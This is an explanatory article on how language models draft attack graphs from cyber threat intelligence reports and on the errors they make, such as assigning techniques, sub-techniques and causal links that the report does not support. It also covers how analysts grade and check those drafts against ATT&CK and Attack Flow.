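# Unsupported techniques and causal links in AI-drafted threat intelligence, and how analysts check them

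## How threat reports are turned into attack graphs

Cyber threat intelligence (CTI) is evidence and analysis about attackers and their methods, prepared to help defenders decide what to do. Much of it is shared in threat reports, which are written accounts of an attack, a campaign or a family of malware. Security software cannot act on prose, which makes up most of a report, so analysts convert reports into structured data such as attack graphs. An attack graph is a diagram or data file whose nodes are the steps of an attack and whose links show how they relate. Large language models (LLMs) can draft these graphs, but the drafts sometimes include techniques that the report does not attribute to the attack, or links between steps that it does not state, and an invented step looks the same on the graph as a reported one.

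### Who writes threat reports and who uses them

Security vendors, research organisations and incident-response teams publish threat reports after investigating an incident (Valletta, Longo and colleagues, *TRACE-CTI*, 2026). Publication helps because attackers reuse an attack against many targets, while each target sees only one instance of it (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, *A SoK for SoCs*, 2026).

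The main readers work in security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that monitor an organisation's systems and handle alerts. Detection engineers turn a reported behaviour into a rule that raises an alert when the behaviour appears. Threat hunters search their own logs for traces of an intrusion that raised no alert. Incident responders, who contain an intrusion already under way, use reports on the same attacker to decide where to look next. Security operations was the most common use of CTI, at 71%, in a survey of 401 professionals reported by the SANS Institute, a training organisation, in *91% of CISOs Value Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026).

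Many people who read threat reports also write them, so a mistaken claim can pass from one report into the next. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts at Microsoft sort incoming articles by priority, search for more material on the incidents they keep, and then draft a report for customers. It adds that analysing the incident in one article typically takes several hours.

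### ATT&CK and STIX

To compare reports, analysts need common names for what attackers do. They usually take these from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines the catalogue's levels. A tactic is the attacker's goal, such as gaining access to credentials. A technique is the way the attacker pursues that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. A procedure is what a particular attacker did.

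Technique T1078, Valid Accounts, shows how the levels fit together. An attacker using it logs in with an existing account's credentials. Its four sub-techniques, T1078.001 to T1078.004, cover default, domain, local and cloud accounts. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017) lists several goals for the technique, including initial access, persistence (keeping a foothold) and privilege escalation (gaining greater rights). It also lists procedures that use the technique for different goals. The group APT29 used a compromised account to enter an organisation's virtual private network, while the group Chimera used a valid account to keep its foothold through a scheduled task. MITRE also notes that tactics have no fixed order, so whoever draws the graph cannot get the sequence of steps from a list of ATT&CK identifiers alone.

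Version 20 of ATT&CK, which MITRE released in October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). In April, MITRE had split the Defense Evasion tactic into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to that month's *Updates* (2026). Because the catalogue changes, a mapping to ATT&CK is exact only if it includes the version number. In the SANS Institute's *SANS 2025 CTI Survey* (2025), 86% of respondents used ATT&CK.

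The common format for exchanging the results is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard of the industry body OASIS. OASIS's *Introduction to Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX)* describes files in which objects are nodes and relationships are links. In its example, a campaign is attributed to a threat actor who uses a piece of malware. The malware communicates with a server at a named domain and uses technique T1547.001, which makes a program start whenever the computer does. STIX specifies how to write such statements, usually in JSON, a plain-text data format, but a file can pass every format check and still attribute to the attacker something that nobody observed.

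### Four things called an attack graph

The term "attack graph" refers to several different things. Vasan and colleagues describe a hypothetical intrusion that helps distinguish them. An employee opens a PDF email attachment, and a script inside it downloads malware from a remote server. The malware contacts a command-and-control server, through which the attacker sends it orders, and starts scanning the internal network. It finds a database service with the Log4Shell flaw, exploits it to gain access, and sends gigabytes of sensitive data out over an encrypted channel.

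**Logical graphs** are built from a network's configuration. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) presented a program that does this. Scanners list each machine's vulnerabilities and settings, a firewall tool supplies the permitted connections, and 24 general rules, written in the logic language Datalog, describe how attacks work. Under one rule, an attacker can run code on a machine with the rights of a program there if the program listens on a port the attacker can reach and has a flaw that can be exploited remotely to gain privileges. This conclusion can satisfy a condition of another rule, so the program can build paths across many machines. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) describes the nodes of the resulting graph as logical statements about system state or attacker capabilities. Because MulVAL computes what is possible, it could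 connect the vulnerable database to an outside attacker even if nobody had ever sent the email.

**Provenance graphs** are built from system logs. *No Data?* (2025) describes their nodes as processes, files and network connections, and their links as logged events such as reads, writes and connections. For the same intrusion, a provenance graph might link the PDF reader to the script it started, and the script to the remote address. Researchers often call these links causal, meaning that data or control passed from one item to the other, but the links do not show what the attacker was trying to do.

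**Knowledge graphs** connect entities such as threat actors, malware, tools and servers. A typical link records that a piece of malware communicates with a certain server. Such a graph can be complete and correct without showing the order of events.

**Flows of techniques** come from a written report. Each node is a step in the attack, usually with an ATT&CK identifier, and the links show which steps followed or enabled others. *MM-AttacKG* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) records each event as a subject, action, object, time and ATT&CK label. For the database step, these might be the malware, "exploits", the database service, a position in the sequence, and a technique number.

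From here on, "attack graph" means a graph drawn from a threat report. Its arrows look like those in the other kinds of graph but have a different basis. A link in MulVAL is based on a rule and a scanned configuration, and a link in a provenance graph is based on a logged event. A link drawn from a report is based only on the writer's sentences and someone's reading of them. *ActMiner* (2025) describes a threat-hunting method that uses two of these kinds together, taking a graph drawn from a report as a query and aligning it with a provenance graph built from an organisation's logs.

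### From text to graph

Model pipelines differ in detail but mostly go through the same stages. The security company SentinelOne describes a complete pipeline in *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph*.

The first stage prepares the text. Software strips menus, scripts and page styling from the web page and keeps headings, paragraphs, lists and tables. Some systems then cut the text into sentences or passages, while others give the model the whole report. This stage involves little interpretation, but it can lose evidence. For example, reports often show command lines and program output as screenshots, which a text-only pipeline drops. MM-AttacKG uses a model to read these images. AttacKG+, the system it builds on, has an LLM rewrite the report before extracting anything, so its later stages work from the rewrite instead of the writer's own words.

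Next, the model lists the attacker's actions. It must leave out other material in the report, such as advice on defence or an account of an earlier campaign, which the writer does not always separate clearly from the attack. The model must also decide where one action ends and the next begins. *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 classes of behaviour to make this decision more consistent. When a sentence says that a victim opens a malicious PDF and downloads a second document, its system records two steps, a user action and a download.

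The model then assigns a technique to each action. Some systems first retrieve likely entries from the ATT&CK catalogue and give them to the model with the passage. This narrows the choice, but the model still has to match a writer's phrase to a formal definition, and the phrase may lack the detail that the definition requires. The made-up intrusion contains two such cases. Vasan and colleagues map its PowerShell execution to T1059.001, the sub-technique for PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows. Their narrative mentions only "an embedded script", so a model given only the narrative could justify only the parent technique, T1059. They map the exploitation of Log4Shell to T1190, Exploit Public-Facing Application. In the narrative, however, the malware finds the database while scanning the internal network, and ATT&CK has another entry, T1210, Exploitation of Remote Services, for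 attacks on internal machines by someone already inside the network. The right label depends on where the database was and how the malware reached it.

Connecting the steps is the hardest part for the model. SentinelOne's pipeline infers the chronological order of the actions and draws directed links to match. To claim that one step enabled another, a model also needs the precondition of the later step (what must be true before it can happen) and the postcondition of the earlier one (what is true after it). Hou and colleagues observe that reports rarely spell these out, often leaving them implicit or scattered across paragraphs. Their system therefore has a model propose them, once from the passage around the step and once from the whole report. A check then looks for preconditions that neither the starting facts nor any earlier step supplies, and a repair stage fixes the gaps. The resulting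 chain is consistent, but that doesn't mean the report described it. In the made-up intrusion, a causal link from the database to the outgoing data implies that the data came from the database, which is the natural reading, but the narrative doesn't include the source of the data.

Finally, the program exports the graph in STIX or the organisation's own format, and attaches indicators such as network addresses and file hashes to the steps that involve them. Information can be lost at this stage. Valletta and colleagues point out that systems often store the extracted labels without the evidence and history behind them, so a model's guess can look identical to a checked fact.

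SentinelOne considered accepting only very explicit evidence but judged this impractical because so much of what analysts want from a report is implied. Its prompts instead define three grades of evidence: high when the text is explicit, medium when several observations strongly imply the claim, and low when the cue is weak. SentinelOne instructs the model to ignore low-grade evidence and also lets it answer "None" for the attributes of indicators. Teams accept some risk because the models are faster. Human analysts took an average of 41 minutes per report, while the models, which ranged from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.2 and included two Claude 4.5 models, took about 3.3. Those times cover indicators and their context, but not reconstructing the attack sequence.

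### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers measure such systems against an answer key, usually a set of reports that human experts have labelled. Precision is the share of a system's outputs that are right. Recall is the share of the right answers that the system finds. F1 combines them into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the experts found 20 techniques in a report. One model lists 10 techniques, 9 of which are on the experts' list. Its precision is 9/10, or 0.90, its recall is 9/20, or 0.45, and its F1 is 0.60. Another model lists 30 techniques, 15 of which are on the experts' list. Its precision is 15/30, or 0.50, its recall is 15/20, or 0.75, and its F1 is also 0.60, even though it lists 15 wrong techniques and the first model lists only 1. Precision is therefore more useful than F1 for judging unsupported claims. However, it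 counts choosing the wrong one of two closely related techniques as the same error as listing a technique with no basis in the text, and it does not identify which entries are wrong.

### How far practice has adopted these tools

Practitioners still do much of this work with scripts and by hand. Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 people at five organisations who routinely produce and share CTI, and asked for their main approaches, with more than one answer allowed. Fifteen chose scripted parsing, 13 manual analysis, 5 machine learning and 3 LLMs. The sample is small, and the question was about producing CTI from logs, so the answers are only indirect evidence of how people read reports. Thirteen of the 18 saw a role for AI in mapping events to attacker techniques, but 16 questioned whether AI could filter raw logs reliably.

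Larger surveys show wider use of AI in general. The share of organisations that use it somewhere in their CTI work rose from just over a third in the 2025 SANS survey to 45% in the 2026 survey, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. According to Flare's *6 Key Findings from the SANS CTI Survey*, the most common use was summarising and report writing, at 56%, followed by "data parsing, normalization, and information extraction" at 46%. Since only 45% use AI at all, these percentages must refer to a smaller group, probably the organisations that use AI. If so, about one organisation in five uses AI to parse or extract threat data. The number that use it to draw attack graphs is unknown, but tools for doing so are readily available. The latest release of MITRE's *Attack Flow*, a language and toolset for describing flows of techniques, includes LLM-assisted drafting.

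For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued LLMs for repetitive work such as reporting and summarising threat intelligence, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. An AI-drafted attack graph can be used for both, because a team may request it as a summary and then write detection rules from it.

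## What the nodes and links of an attack graph claim

A team that writes detection rules from an attack graph relies on every box and arrow in it. Readers can interpret the arrows in several ways because, unlike the boxes, they have no labels. Attack Flow, MITRE's language for describing flows of techniques, has a strict written definition of what its arrows mean.

### Attack Flow's objects and effects

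Attack Flow extends STIX. *Language*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group within MITRE, defines the objects that Attack Flow adds. An action is one use of a technique by the attacker. An asset is whatever the action changes or depends on, such as a machine, an account or a person. A condition describes a state, such as "Adversary possesses a phishing domain". It can have two exits, one for when the condition holds and one for when it doesn't, so a graph can show what an attacker did after an exploit failed. An operator joins several paths. AND lets the flow continue only if all of them have succeeded, while OR lets it continue if at least one has.

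Effects connect these objects. An effect is the outcome of an action, such as an open port on a firewall, a password the attacker has learned, or the ability to run code on a machine. Later actions may depend on that effect. If logging in to a remote service requires both an open port and a password, an analyst can connect the two actions that supplied them to an AND operator, and the operator to the login.

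When an arrow runs from one action to another, "the second one can only execute when the first one completes successfully". An arrow from A to B therefore means that A succeeded and that B could not have happened without it, and a report that only mentions both steps supports neither claim.

MITRE's own guidance is looser in places. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Cyber Threat Intelligence* advises analysts to put a report's behaviours in chronological order and then assign a technique to each. The Center's *Defensive Posture* builds a diagram from four Windows log entries, ordered by timestamp. On the afternoon of 24 February 2025, someone used PowerShell to list documents in a folder, and 75 seconds later someone deleted the folder's files. About an hour after that, an account called JaneAdmin created a new account, hackeradmin. The next day someone ran Mimikatz, a tool that extracts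 passwords from a computer's memory.

According to the log, Mimikatz ran under JaneAdmin, not the new account. An arrow from the account's creation to the password theft gives the correct order, but the logs contain no evidence that the theft depended on the new account. A reader who applied the strict definition to this diagram would misunderstand the attack.

### The confidence scale

Attack Flow also lets an author record their confidence in an object as a number from 0 to 100. Few analysts can justify a figure like 63, so the Center for Threat-Informed Defense ties ranges of numbers to seven terms.

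| Term | Value | Range | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculation | 0 | 0 | Purely hypothetical, such as a "what if" |
| Very doubtful | 10 | 1–20 | Very unlikely: all the available evidence is against it, or the source may be biased |
| Doubtful | 30 | 21–40 | Unlikely: most of the evidence is against it |
| Even odds | 50 | 41–60 | The evidence is evenly balanced |
| Probable | 70 | 61–80 | Likely: most of the evidence supports it |
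| Very probable | 90 | 81–99 | Very likely: all the available evidence supports it |
| Certainty | 100 | 100 | Unquestionably true |

The lowest values on the scale are easy to misread. A value of 10 usually means that the evidence is against a claim, while 0 means that the author imagined it. A program that sorts by number will therefore rank an imagined step below one that all the evidence contradicts, even though the imagined step may be quite plausible.

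A bigger limitation for causal links is that an author can record confidence in an object, such as an action, but not in the arrow that leads to it. The file stores an arrow only as an identifier in a list of the objects that come next, with no field for confidence, a source or an explanation.

One way around this is to put a condition on the path, since a condition is an object with its own description and confidence. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Best Practices* recommends something similar for the ends of a graph. If nobody knows how the attacker got in, the flow should begin with a condition that records this, and if there are several possible ways in, an OR operator should join them. The same approach would work for a gap in the middle. However, the guidance also lets authors leave out conditions where the connection is obvious, as when the destructive malware NotPetya creates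 a scheduled task to reboot the machine and the machine then reboots. That seems reasonable, but when the connection is less obvious, a reader who sees only an arrow has no stated dependency to check.

### Four ways to read an arrow

Someone looking at an arrow from A to B may take it to mean any of four things:

- A and B often occur together in attacks.
- B came after A.
- B needed A.
- A produced B.

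Only the last two are causal links. A drafter may have grounds for a weaker reading while the audience assumes a stronger one.

**Occurring together** means that the same techniques appeared together in other attacks. For *Technique Inference Engine*, Turner, Carenzo and colleagues (2025) collected 6,236 threat reports with ATT&CK labels and trained a program to suggest further techniques from those already observed. Its top 20 suggestions contained, on average, over 40% of the techniques that the researchers had held back for testing. Such suggestions are useful to a threat hunter deciding where to look, and the current release of Attack Flow offers them to people drawing flows, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Published Projects*.

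The suggestions are poor evidence for an arrow, though. The most common technique in the collection, T1059 (Command and Scripting Interpreter), appears in 2,069 of the reports, so an unrelated technique would still share a report with it about a third of the time. The training data also records only which techniques each report contains, not their order, so a technique that the program ranks highly could as easily have come before the observed ones as after them.

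Even a system meant to read the order of techniques from text can depend heavily on co-occurrence. In *Mining Temporal Attack Patterns from Cyberthreat Intelligence Reports*, Rahman, Wroblewski and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to predict how techniques in a report relate in time. The best one reached an F1 of 0.71 when its inputs included how often pairs of techniques appear together in ATT&CK's records of past attackers and malware. Without those inputs, the same type of classifier scored 0.40. Past attacks are evidently a good guide to what usually happens, but a prediction that uses them rests partly on material outside the report.

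**Coming after** is a claim about one attack, and the writer has to supply the evidence for it. The position of a sentence isn't enough, because many reports group events by theme instead of telling them in order. Rahman and colleagues excluded reports of that kind from their data. Even in the reports they kept, order was hard to judge. When two annotators separately decided whether one sentence described something that happened after the events of another, their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.40. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.)

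The order of two actions doesn't show that the second depended on the first, either. One report in their study lists built-in Windows commands that the attackers ran, including one that identifies the current user and others that check the time. The attackers didn't need the user's name to check the time, and the researchers classed the two discoveries as independent actions in the same phase of the attack.

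**Needing** can be put in the notation that Hou and colleagues use for their check on preconditions. Let F₀ be the set of facts that are true at the start, and Post(k) the set of postconditions of step k. A precondition p of step B has no known source if

p ∉ F₀ and p ∉ Post(k) for every step k before B.

If p is in Post(A), then A could have enabled B, but something else may also have supplied p. To show that B needed A, an analyst must also establish that p was not in F₀ and that no other earlier step, reported or not, produced it. Suppose an attacker opens a firewall port and later connects to a service behind the firewall. Opening the port could have enabled the connection, but if an administrator had already made the service reachable by another route, the attacker didn't need to open the port. A report seldom describes the rest of the firewall's settings, so readers may be unable to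 tell whether that step was necessary.

**Producing** is a separate claim. An open port lets an attacker connect but doesn't cause the connection. One report in Rahman and colleagues' study describes a user who opened a file and then saw a prompt to enable macros, small programs embedded in a document. Enabling them started the malware. Opening the file was necessary for this route but didn't start the malware, because the user could have refused the prompt. A step that produces a result isn't necessarily needed for it either, because the attacker might have had another way to start the malware.

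The writer's choice of words often determines which reading a report supports. "Then" and "subsequently" support the reading that one technique followed another, "using" and "allowed" can support the reading that one required the other, and "triggered" supports the reading that one caused the other. Some phrases fall between these readings. Rahman and colleagues quote a report in which the attackers created a scheduled task "to assist in execution of the keylogger", a program that records keystrokes, and label the pair as one technique requiring the other. The quoted sentence supports the weaker claim that the attackers created the task to help run the keylogger. They might have been able to run it without the task.

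People with clear instructions can agree well on cause and effect. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Causality Between Entities and Events from CTI Reports*, labelled whether each person, organisation or system in a news article caused an event, was affected by it, or neither. An independent annotator's labels for 2,560 pairs matched theirs with a kappa of 0.85. The two sets of labels almost never differed on the direction of causation. In most disagreements, the original labels marked a pair as unrelated and the independent annotator marked it as causal. Each pair links a participant to an event rather than one attack step to another, so the result is only indirect evidence about attack graphs. Still, it suggests that reviewers should check whether a causal link exists before they check its direction.

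### Four grades of support

Whether an arrow or a box is acceptable depends on how the report supports it. That support falls into one of four grades. The examples in the table refer to an invented passage: "The attacker used PowerShell on a workstation to download a compressed file. The firewall blocked every attempt to upload data."

| Grade | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The writer says it | The attacker used PowerShell |
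| Implied | It must hold if the report is true | The attacker could run commands on the workstation |
| Conjectured | It is plausible, but the report leaves it open | The compressed file contained malware |
| Contradicted | The report rules it out | The attacker uploaded data through the firewall |

Implied and conjectured claims are the hardest to tell apart. One test is to imagine a case in which every sentence of the report is true but the claim is false. The claim is implied if such a case would require computers to work differently, and conjectured if it would require only an attacker who behaved unusually. An implied claim can therefore rest on knowledge of technology, but not on knowledge of what attackers tend to do. SentinelOne's medium grade of evidence, for claims that several observations strongly imply, can include claims of either kind.

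The test is demanding, and many conjectured claims will turn out to be true. An analyst should therefore record support, which is how a claim relates to the text, separately from confidence, which is how likely the claim is to be true. An experienced analyst might reasonably give a conjectured step a confidence of 70 and a stated step only 30 if the writer has a poor track record.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense works through a report on the hacking group MuddyWater by Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research team. The researchers thought it "highly likely" that the attack began with PDF files sent by email. A graph that includes the emails with a confidence of 90 preserves that uncertainty, but a confidence of 100 would wrongly present Cisco's judgement as certain.

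Omissions are also hard to classify. Turner and colleagues note that threat reports chronically leave techniques out, because investigators miss things, favour some kinds of evidence, or keep sensitive details private. If a report doesn't mention a technique, its use is conjectured at best, but not contradicted. The same usually applies to "we found no evidence of data theft", unless the writer adds that the surviving logs would have shown it. But "the attackers never got beyond the first machine" contradicts any later step on another machine.

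Sometimes a writer offers alternatives, such as entry through either a phishing email or an exposed server. The writer states that one of the two happened, but each one alone is conjecture, so a graph should show both with an OR operator instead of picking the more familiar one.

Links need their own grade because the link between two stated steps can still be conjecture. An arrow from A to B also claims that A took place, so the arrow can't be better supported than A. Dates can also rule out a link. In the Windows logs, Mimikatz ran almost a day after JaneAdmin created the new account, so an arrow from that run to the account's creation must be wrong.

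### When inferring a technique is legitimate

Analysts who accepted only the techniques that a report names would miss most of its references to techniques. For *AnnoCTR* (Lange, Müller and colleagues, 2024), a specialist marked the techniques in 120 threat reports and found 1,098 explicit mentions and 2,292 implicit ones. An explicit mention uses the technique's name or a close synonym, while an implicit one gives a description from which the reader must infer the technique.

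In one of their example sentences, computers infected with the malware Emotet received commands to download and run a second program, Trickbot. The specialist labelled this T1105, Ingress Tool Transfer, which covers bringing tools or files into a compromised network from outside. The inference is sound because the sentence describes the behaviour that defines the technique, even though it doesn't name it. However, the sentence doesn't confirm that the download worked. This hardly matters for a list of techniques, but it matters for an Attack Flow arrow from the download to a later step, because the arrow means that the download succeeded.

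Competent people draw these inferences differently. Lange and colleagues asked a second professional, with five years' experience but no extended training for the task, to label a sample of the reports. The two people's lists of techniques for each report matched with an average F1 of only 54%. The researchers expect that more training would raise the figure. Even so, a difference between a model's list and one expert's doesn't by itself prove that the model invented something.

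It helps if whoever makes an inference cites the evidence span, the exact passage that supports it. *Semantic Ranking for Automated Adversarial Technique Annotation in Security Text* (2024) notes that some analysts infer techniques without referring to any particular part of a report. The researchers therefore focused on reports in which analysts had marked the relevant text or explained their choices.

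An inference can legitimately be reported as a finding when the passage is about the attack in question, it states or implies each part of the technique's definition, and the label is no more specific than the evidence. A passage that mentions PowerShell also implies the parent technique, Command and Scripting Interpreter. But the "embedded script" in Vasan and colleagues' narrative could be in another language, so the PowerShell sub-technique is a conjecture.

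Conjectures can still belong in a graph if the author labels them. In the MuddyWater case, Cisco couldn't obtain the final program the attack was meant to deliver, so the attackers' goal was unknown. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense nevertheless adds espionage, theft of intellectual property, and ransomware as possible outcomes, taken from Cisco's account of the group's earlier campaigns. It uses the descriptions and confidence values to mark these outcomes as uncertain, and joins them with OR.

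A reader of that graph can see that the outcomes are guesses. If an export dropped the marks that show this, each guess would become an unsupported claim, meaning a technique or link presented as reported although it is only conjectured or is contradicted. Whether a claim is unsupported therefore depends on both what the report contains and how the graph presents the claim.

### A fictional report and its drafted graph

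Suppose a security company publishes a short report on an intrusion, with these five findings:

1. An employee opened an email attachment.
2. The attachment ran a PowerShell script, which contacted an outside server.
3. Two days later, someone logged in to a file server with an administrator's account.
4. Someone copied files from that server to cloud storage.
5. The group responsible is known for stealing passwords from memory with Mimikatz.

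An analyst gives the report to a language model and asks for an attack graph. The model drafts this:

Spearphishing Attachment → PowerShell → OS Credential Dumping → Valid Accounts → Exfiltration to Cloud Storage

The draft reads well, but an analyst who checked it against the five findings would discover that two of its four links lack support.

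## How models assign techniques that the report does not support

The fictional report contains no evidence that anyone stole passwords during the intrusion, yet the drafted graph has a box for OS Credential Dumping. The model may have treated the fifth finding, about the group's past use of Mimikatz, as part of this attack, or it may have inferred from an administrator login alone that the password was stolen.

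In this graph, OS Credential Dumping is an unsupported claim but not a fabricated technique. A fabricated technique has no textual basis in the report, and this report names a password-stealing tool. Published error rates differ partly because some researchers count only fabrications and would find nothing wrong with this draft, while others check each box against the attack and would find an error.

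### Invalid and retired identifiers

The easiest errors to detect are identifiers that ATT&CK doesn't contain. A language model writes "T1078" as text, without checking it against the catalogue. *Beyond Single Reports* (Haque, Hamer and colleagues, 2026) describes a common next step, in which a program searches the model's answer for identifiers with a regular expression, a pattern that matches text of a given form. A pattern for the letter T followed by four digits matches T1078, but it also matches T9999, which doesn't exist.

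Retired identifiers are a milder problem. PowerShell was technique T1086 until 2020, when MITRE introduced sub-techniques and renumbered it T1059.001. A model trained on older reports may still write T1086. The technique it identifies may be right, and software can replace the old number with the new one. An answer such as "T1059, Valid Accounts" is harder to correct, because the number and the name belong to different techniques and a lookup can't determine which one fits the passage.

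Researchers often rule out invalid identifiers in advance, so it is hard to find how often models produce them when nothing prevents it. Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, gave their models a list of all 211 techniques in the version of ATT&CK they used. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, made theirs choose from a fixed set of attack vectors, such as spearphishing attachments and supply chain compromise. Such a list keeps the answers valid, but a model can still choose the wrong entry.

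### Names that resemble the wording

Sometimes a model picks a technique because its name resembles a word in the passage. Ryan and colleagues found several cases when they tested seven open models on text from The DFIR Report, a website that publishes detailed accounts of intrusions. They labelled 2,076 sentences from 83 of these accounts, of which 1,281 sentences described at least one technique and 795 described none. The models then labelled the sentences one at a time. The best, DeepSeek-V2.5 from 2024, reached an F1 of 0.22 with a precision of 0.21, so about four in five of its labels were wrong.

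One sentence describes how the attacker "staged a ransomware binary" on each machine. The annotators labeled this Ingress Tool Transfer because the attacker was copying a program onto the machines. Gemma 3 27B labeled it Data Staged, which covers gathering stolen data in one place before sending it out. A reader of the resulting graph would think the attacker was preparing to steal data rather than encrypt it.

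Another sentence gave a probable reason for the attackers' behaviour, which was to avoid detection rules that look at command-line execution. The annotators assigned no technique to it, but Llama 3.1 70B assigned Hijack Execution Flow, which covers interfering with how an operating system runs programs. Ryan and colleagues trace this error to the words "evade" and "execution".

Models can also confuse techniques that have similar definitions. Haque and colleagues tested 29 extraction methods on 90 reports about three attack campaigns: SolarWinds, XZ Utils and Log4j. Eight of the methods used the language model Llama 3.1 8B with different prompts and training. For the best method, they compared the official description of each wrongly predicted technique with those of the correct ones. The descriptions were close in 5 of 15 errors for SolarWinds, 5 of 26 for XZ Utils and 3 of 24 for Log4j.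 They emphasise the SolarWinds figure, 33.3%, but the total was 13 of 65 errors, or 20%, so similar descriptions explain only a minority of the errors.

One pair that models confused was Develop Capabilities, which covers attackers building their own tools, and Obtain Capabilities, which covers buying, stealing or downloading them. If a report mentions only that the attackers had new malware, either label is a guess.

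The correct choice between some pairs of techniques depends on what the attacker wanted. Büchel, Paladini and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, give the example of an attacker who changes the Windows registry, a database of system settings. The change might count as Modify Registry (T1112), or as Registry Run Keys (T1547.001) if its purpose was to start a program at every login. They note that even a human expert may be unable to tell from a single sentence which technique applies.

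Written guidance on such distinctions helps. Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Semantic Ambiguity*, had a model examine groups of similar sentences with different labels and write notes on how the techniques were alike and how they differed. A model then consulted these notes when labelling new sentences. On expert-labelled sentences from threat reports, the notes raised the average F1 per technique of Qwen3-32B, an open model, from 0.11 to 0.39. GPT-5.2 scored 0.35 without the notes. Even 0.39 is low, so the notes solve only part of the problem.

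### Filling in from what the model knows

Models can add details of past attacks from their training data to what a report states. Suppose a report attributes an intrusion to APT29 and mentions only that the attackers entered the victim's virtual private network. MITRE's entry for Valid Accounts records that APT29 once did this with a compromised account, so a model that learned from that entry may add the technique. But the attackers could have exploited a flaw in the network's software this time. The earlier case makes Valid Accounts more likely, but the technique is still conjecture because the report doesn't establish how the attackers got in.

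A model can also fill a gap in the report without knowing anything about the group. In the fictional intrusion, a model might infer credential dumping from an administrator's login, but the attackers could have bought the password, guessed it or found it in a file. In Haque and colleagues' results, all eight methods based on a language model wrongly predicted Exploit Public-Facing Application, a common way into a network. This may reflect the same kind of assumption, but all eight methods used Llama 3.1 8B, so the error could also be specific to that model.

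Models can also get facts wrong when they answer from their training alone. Mezzi and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 the names and descriptions of hacking groups, without any threat report, and asked for facts about the groups. Before any further training, the models named between 6% and 17% of the vulnerabilities that the groups had exploited, and only 10% to 21% of the vulnerabilities they named were right. They did better on the groups' countries of origin, naming 70% to 78% correctly.

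Newer models have probably memorized more about threat groups, so the techniques they add would be correct more often. But a correct technique can still lack support in the report, and reviewers may find the addition harder to notice because it fits what they already know about the group.

A finished graph doesn't show whether a technique came from the text or from the model's memory, so the rate of this error is hard to measure. One possible test is to replace the group's name with a neutral label and run the model again. If a technique disappears, the name may have prompted it, although analysts would need several runs to rule out ordinary variation in the model's answers.

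### Background mentions treated as part of the attack

A background mention is something the report names but does not attribute to the attack in question. Mezzi and colleagues explain that long reports contain many of these because a report on one campaign often describes other groups that used the same methods, or other methods that the same group used on different occasions. A model has to keep track of which attack each passage is about.

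They tested this on 350 full-length reports, averaging 3,009 words and running up to 21,569. Some earlier studies had reported precision of 0.83 to 0.89 on inputs of about 20 to 100 words. Without worked examples, precision for attack vectors on the full reports was 0.53 for GPT-4o, 0.67 for Mistral and 0.68 for Gemini, and recall was between 0.74 and 0.83. The earlier studies used other tasks and data, so length may not explain the whole difference.

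Worked examples in the prompt lowered GPT-4o's precision to 0.44. Further training on labelled reports raised Gemini's to 0.89, although Mezzi and colleagues conclude that training generally helps little. The published results for the trained GPT-4o and Mistral are identical in all four categories of information, possibly because of a copying error, so Gemini's result is more useful.

In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) counted how many errors came from background mentions, which Mezzi and colleagues had not done, using 315 reports from the same collection. Two inexpensive models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, extracted group names, vulnerability identifiers and technique names. The reference labels listed only the main ones for each campaign. Qian then sampled 360 outputs from the 93 test reports, with 60 for each combination of model and type of information.

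Two other models, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3, checked whether each sampled output appeared in the report, whether it belonged to the attack, and whether the report connected it to the attack as claimed. A third model settled the hard disagreements. Because some kinds of output were deliberately over-sampled, Qian weighted the results to estimate their shares in the full set.

| Judgement | Weighted share |
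|---|---|
| Background mention | 65.6% |
| Part of the attack, but missing from the reference labels | 19.9% |
| Matched the reference labels | 12.7% |
| No support in the text | 1.2% |
| Unresolved, or wrongly connected to the attack | 0.6% |

Qian presents these as shares of false positives (outputs counted as wrong), but the 12.7% that matched the reference labels can't be false positives under the study's own rules. Without them, background mentions make up about 75% of the errors, gaps in the reference labels 23%, and outputs with no support 1.4%. Background mentions are by far the largest group with or without the 12.7%.

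Qian also examined 30 newer reports, from 2022 to 2025, and again found that background mentions were the most common error, at 51.2%. This figure is less certain because the annotating models agreed less on these reports, with a kappa of 0.53 even with borderline cases excluded.

Qian tried requesting only the entities that were central to the attack, to match the focus of the reference labels. This reduced the surplus of group names but not of vulnerabilities or techniques. The main group may be easier to identify because it is often the subject of the whole report. Techniques are scattered through the text, and a model must decide separately whether each one belongs to the attack.

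### Sub-techniques more specific than the text

A model can identify the right technique but choose a sub-technique that the report doesn't support. In the fictional report, someone logged in to a file server with an administrator's account. This supports Valid Accounts, but the account could have been local to the server or part of the Windows domain, the system that manages accounts across a company's network. If the model chooses T1078.002, Domain Accounts, it adds a fact that the report doesn't contain. The difference matters to an incident responder because a stolen domain administrator's account may give access to many machines.

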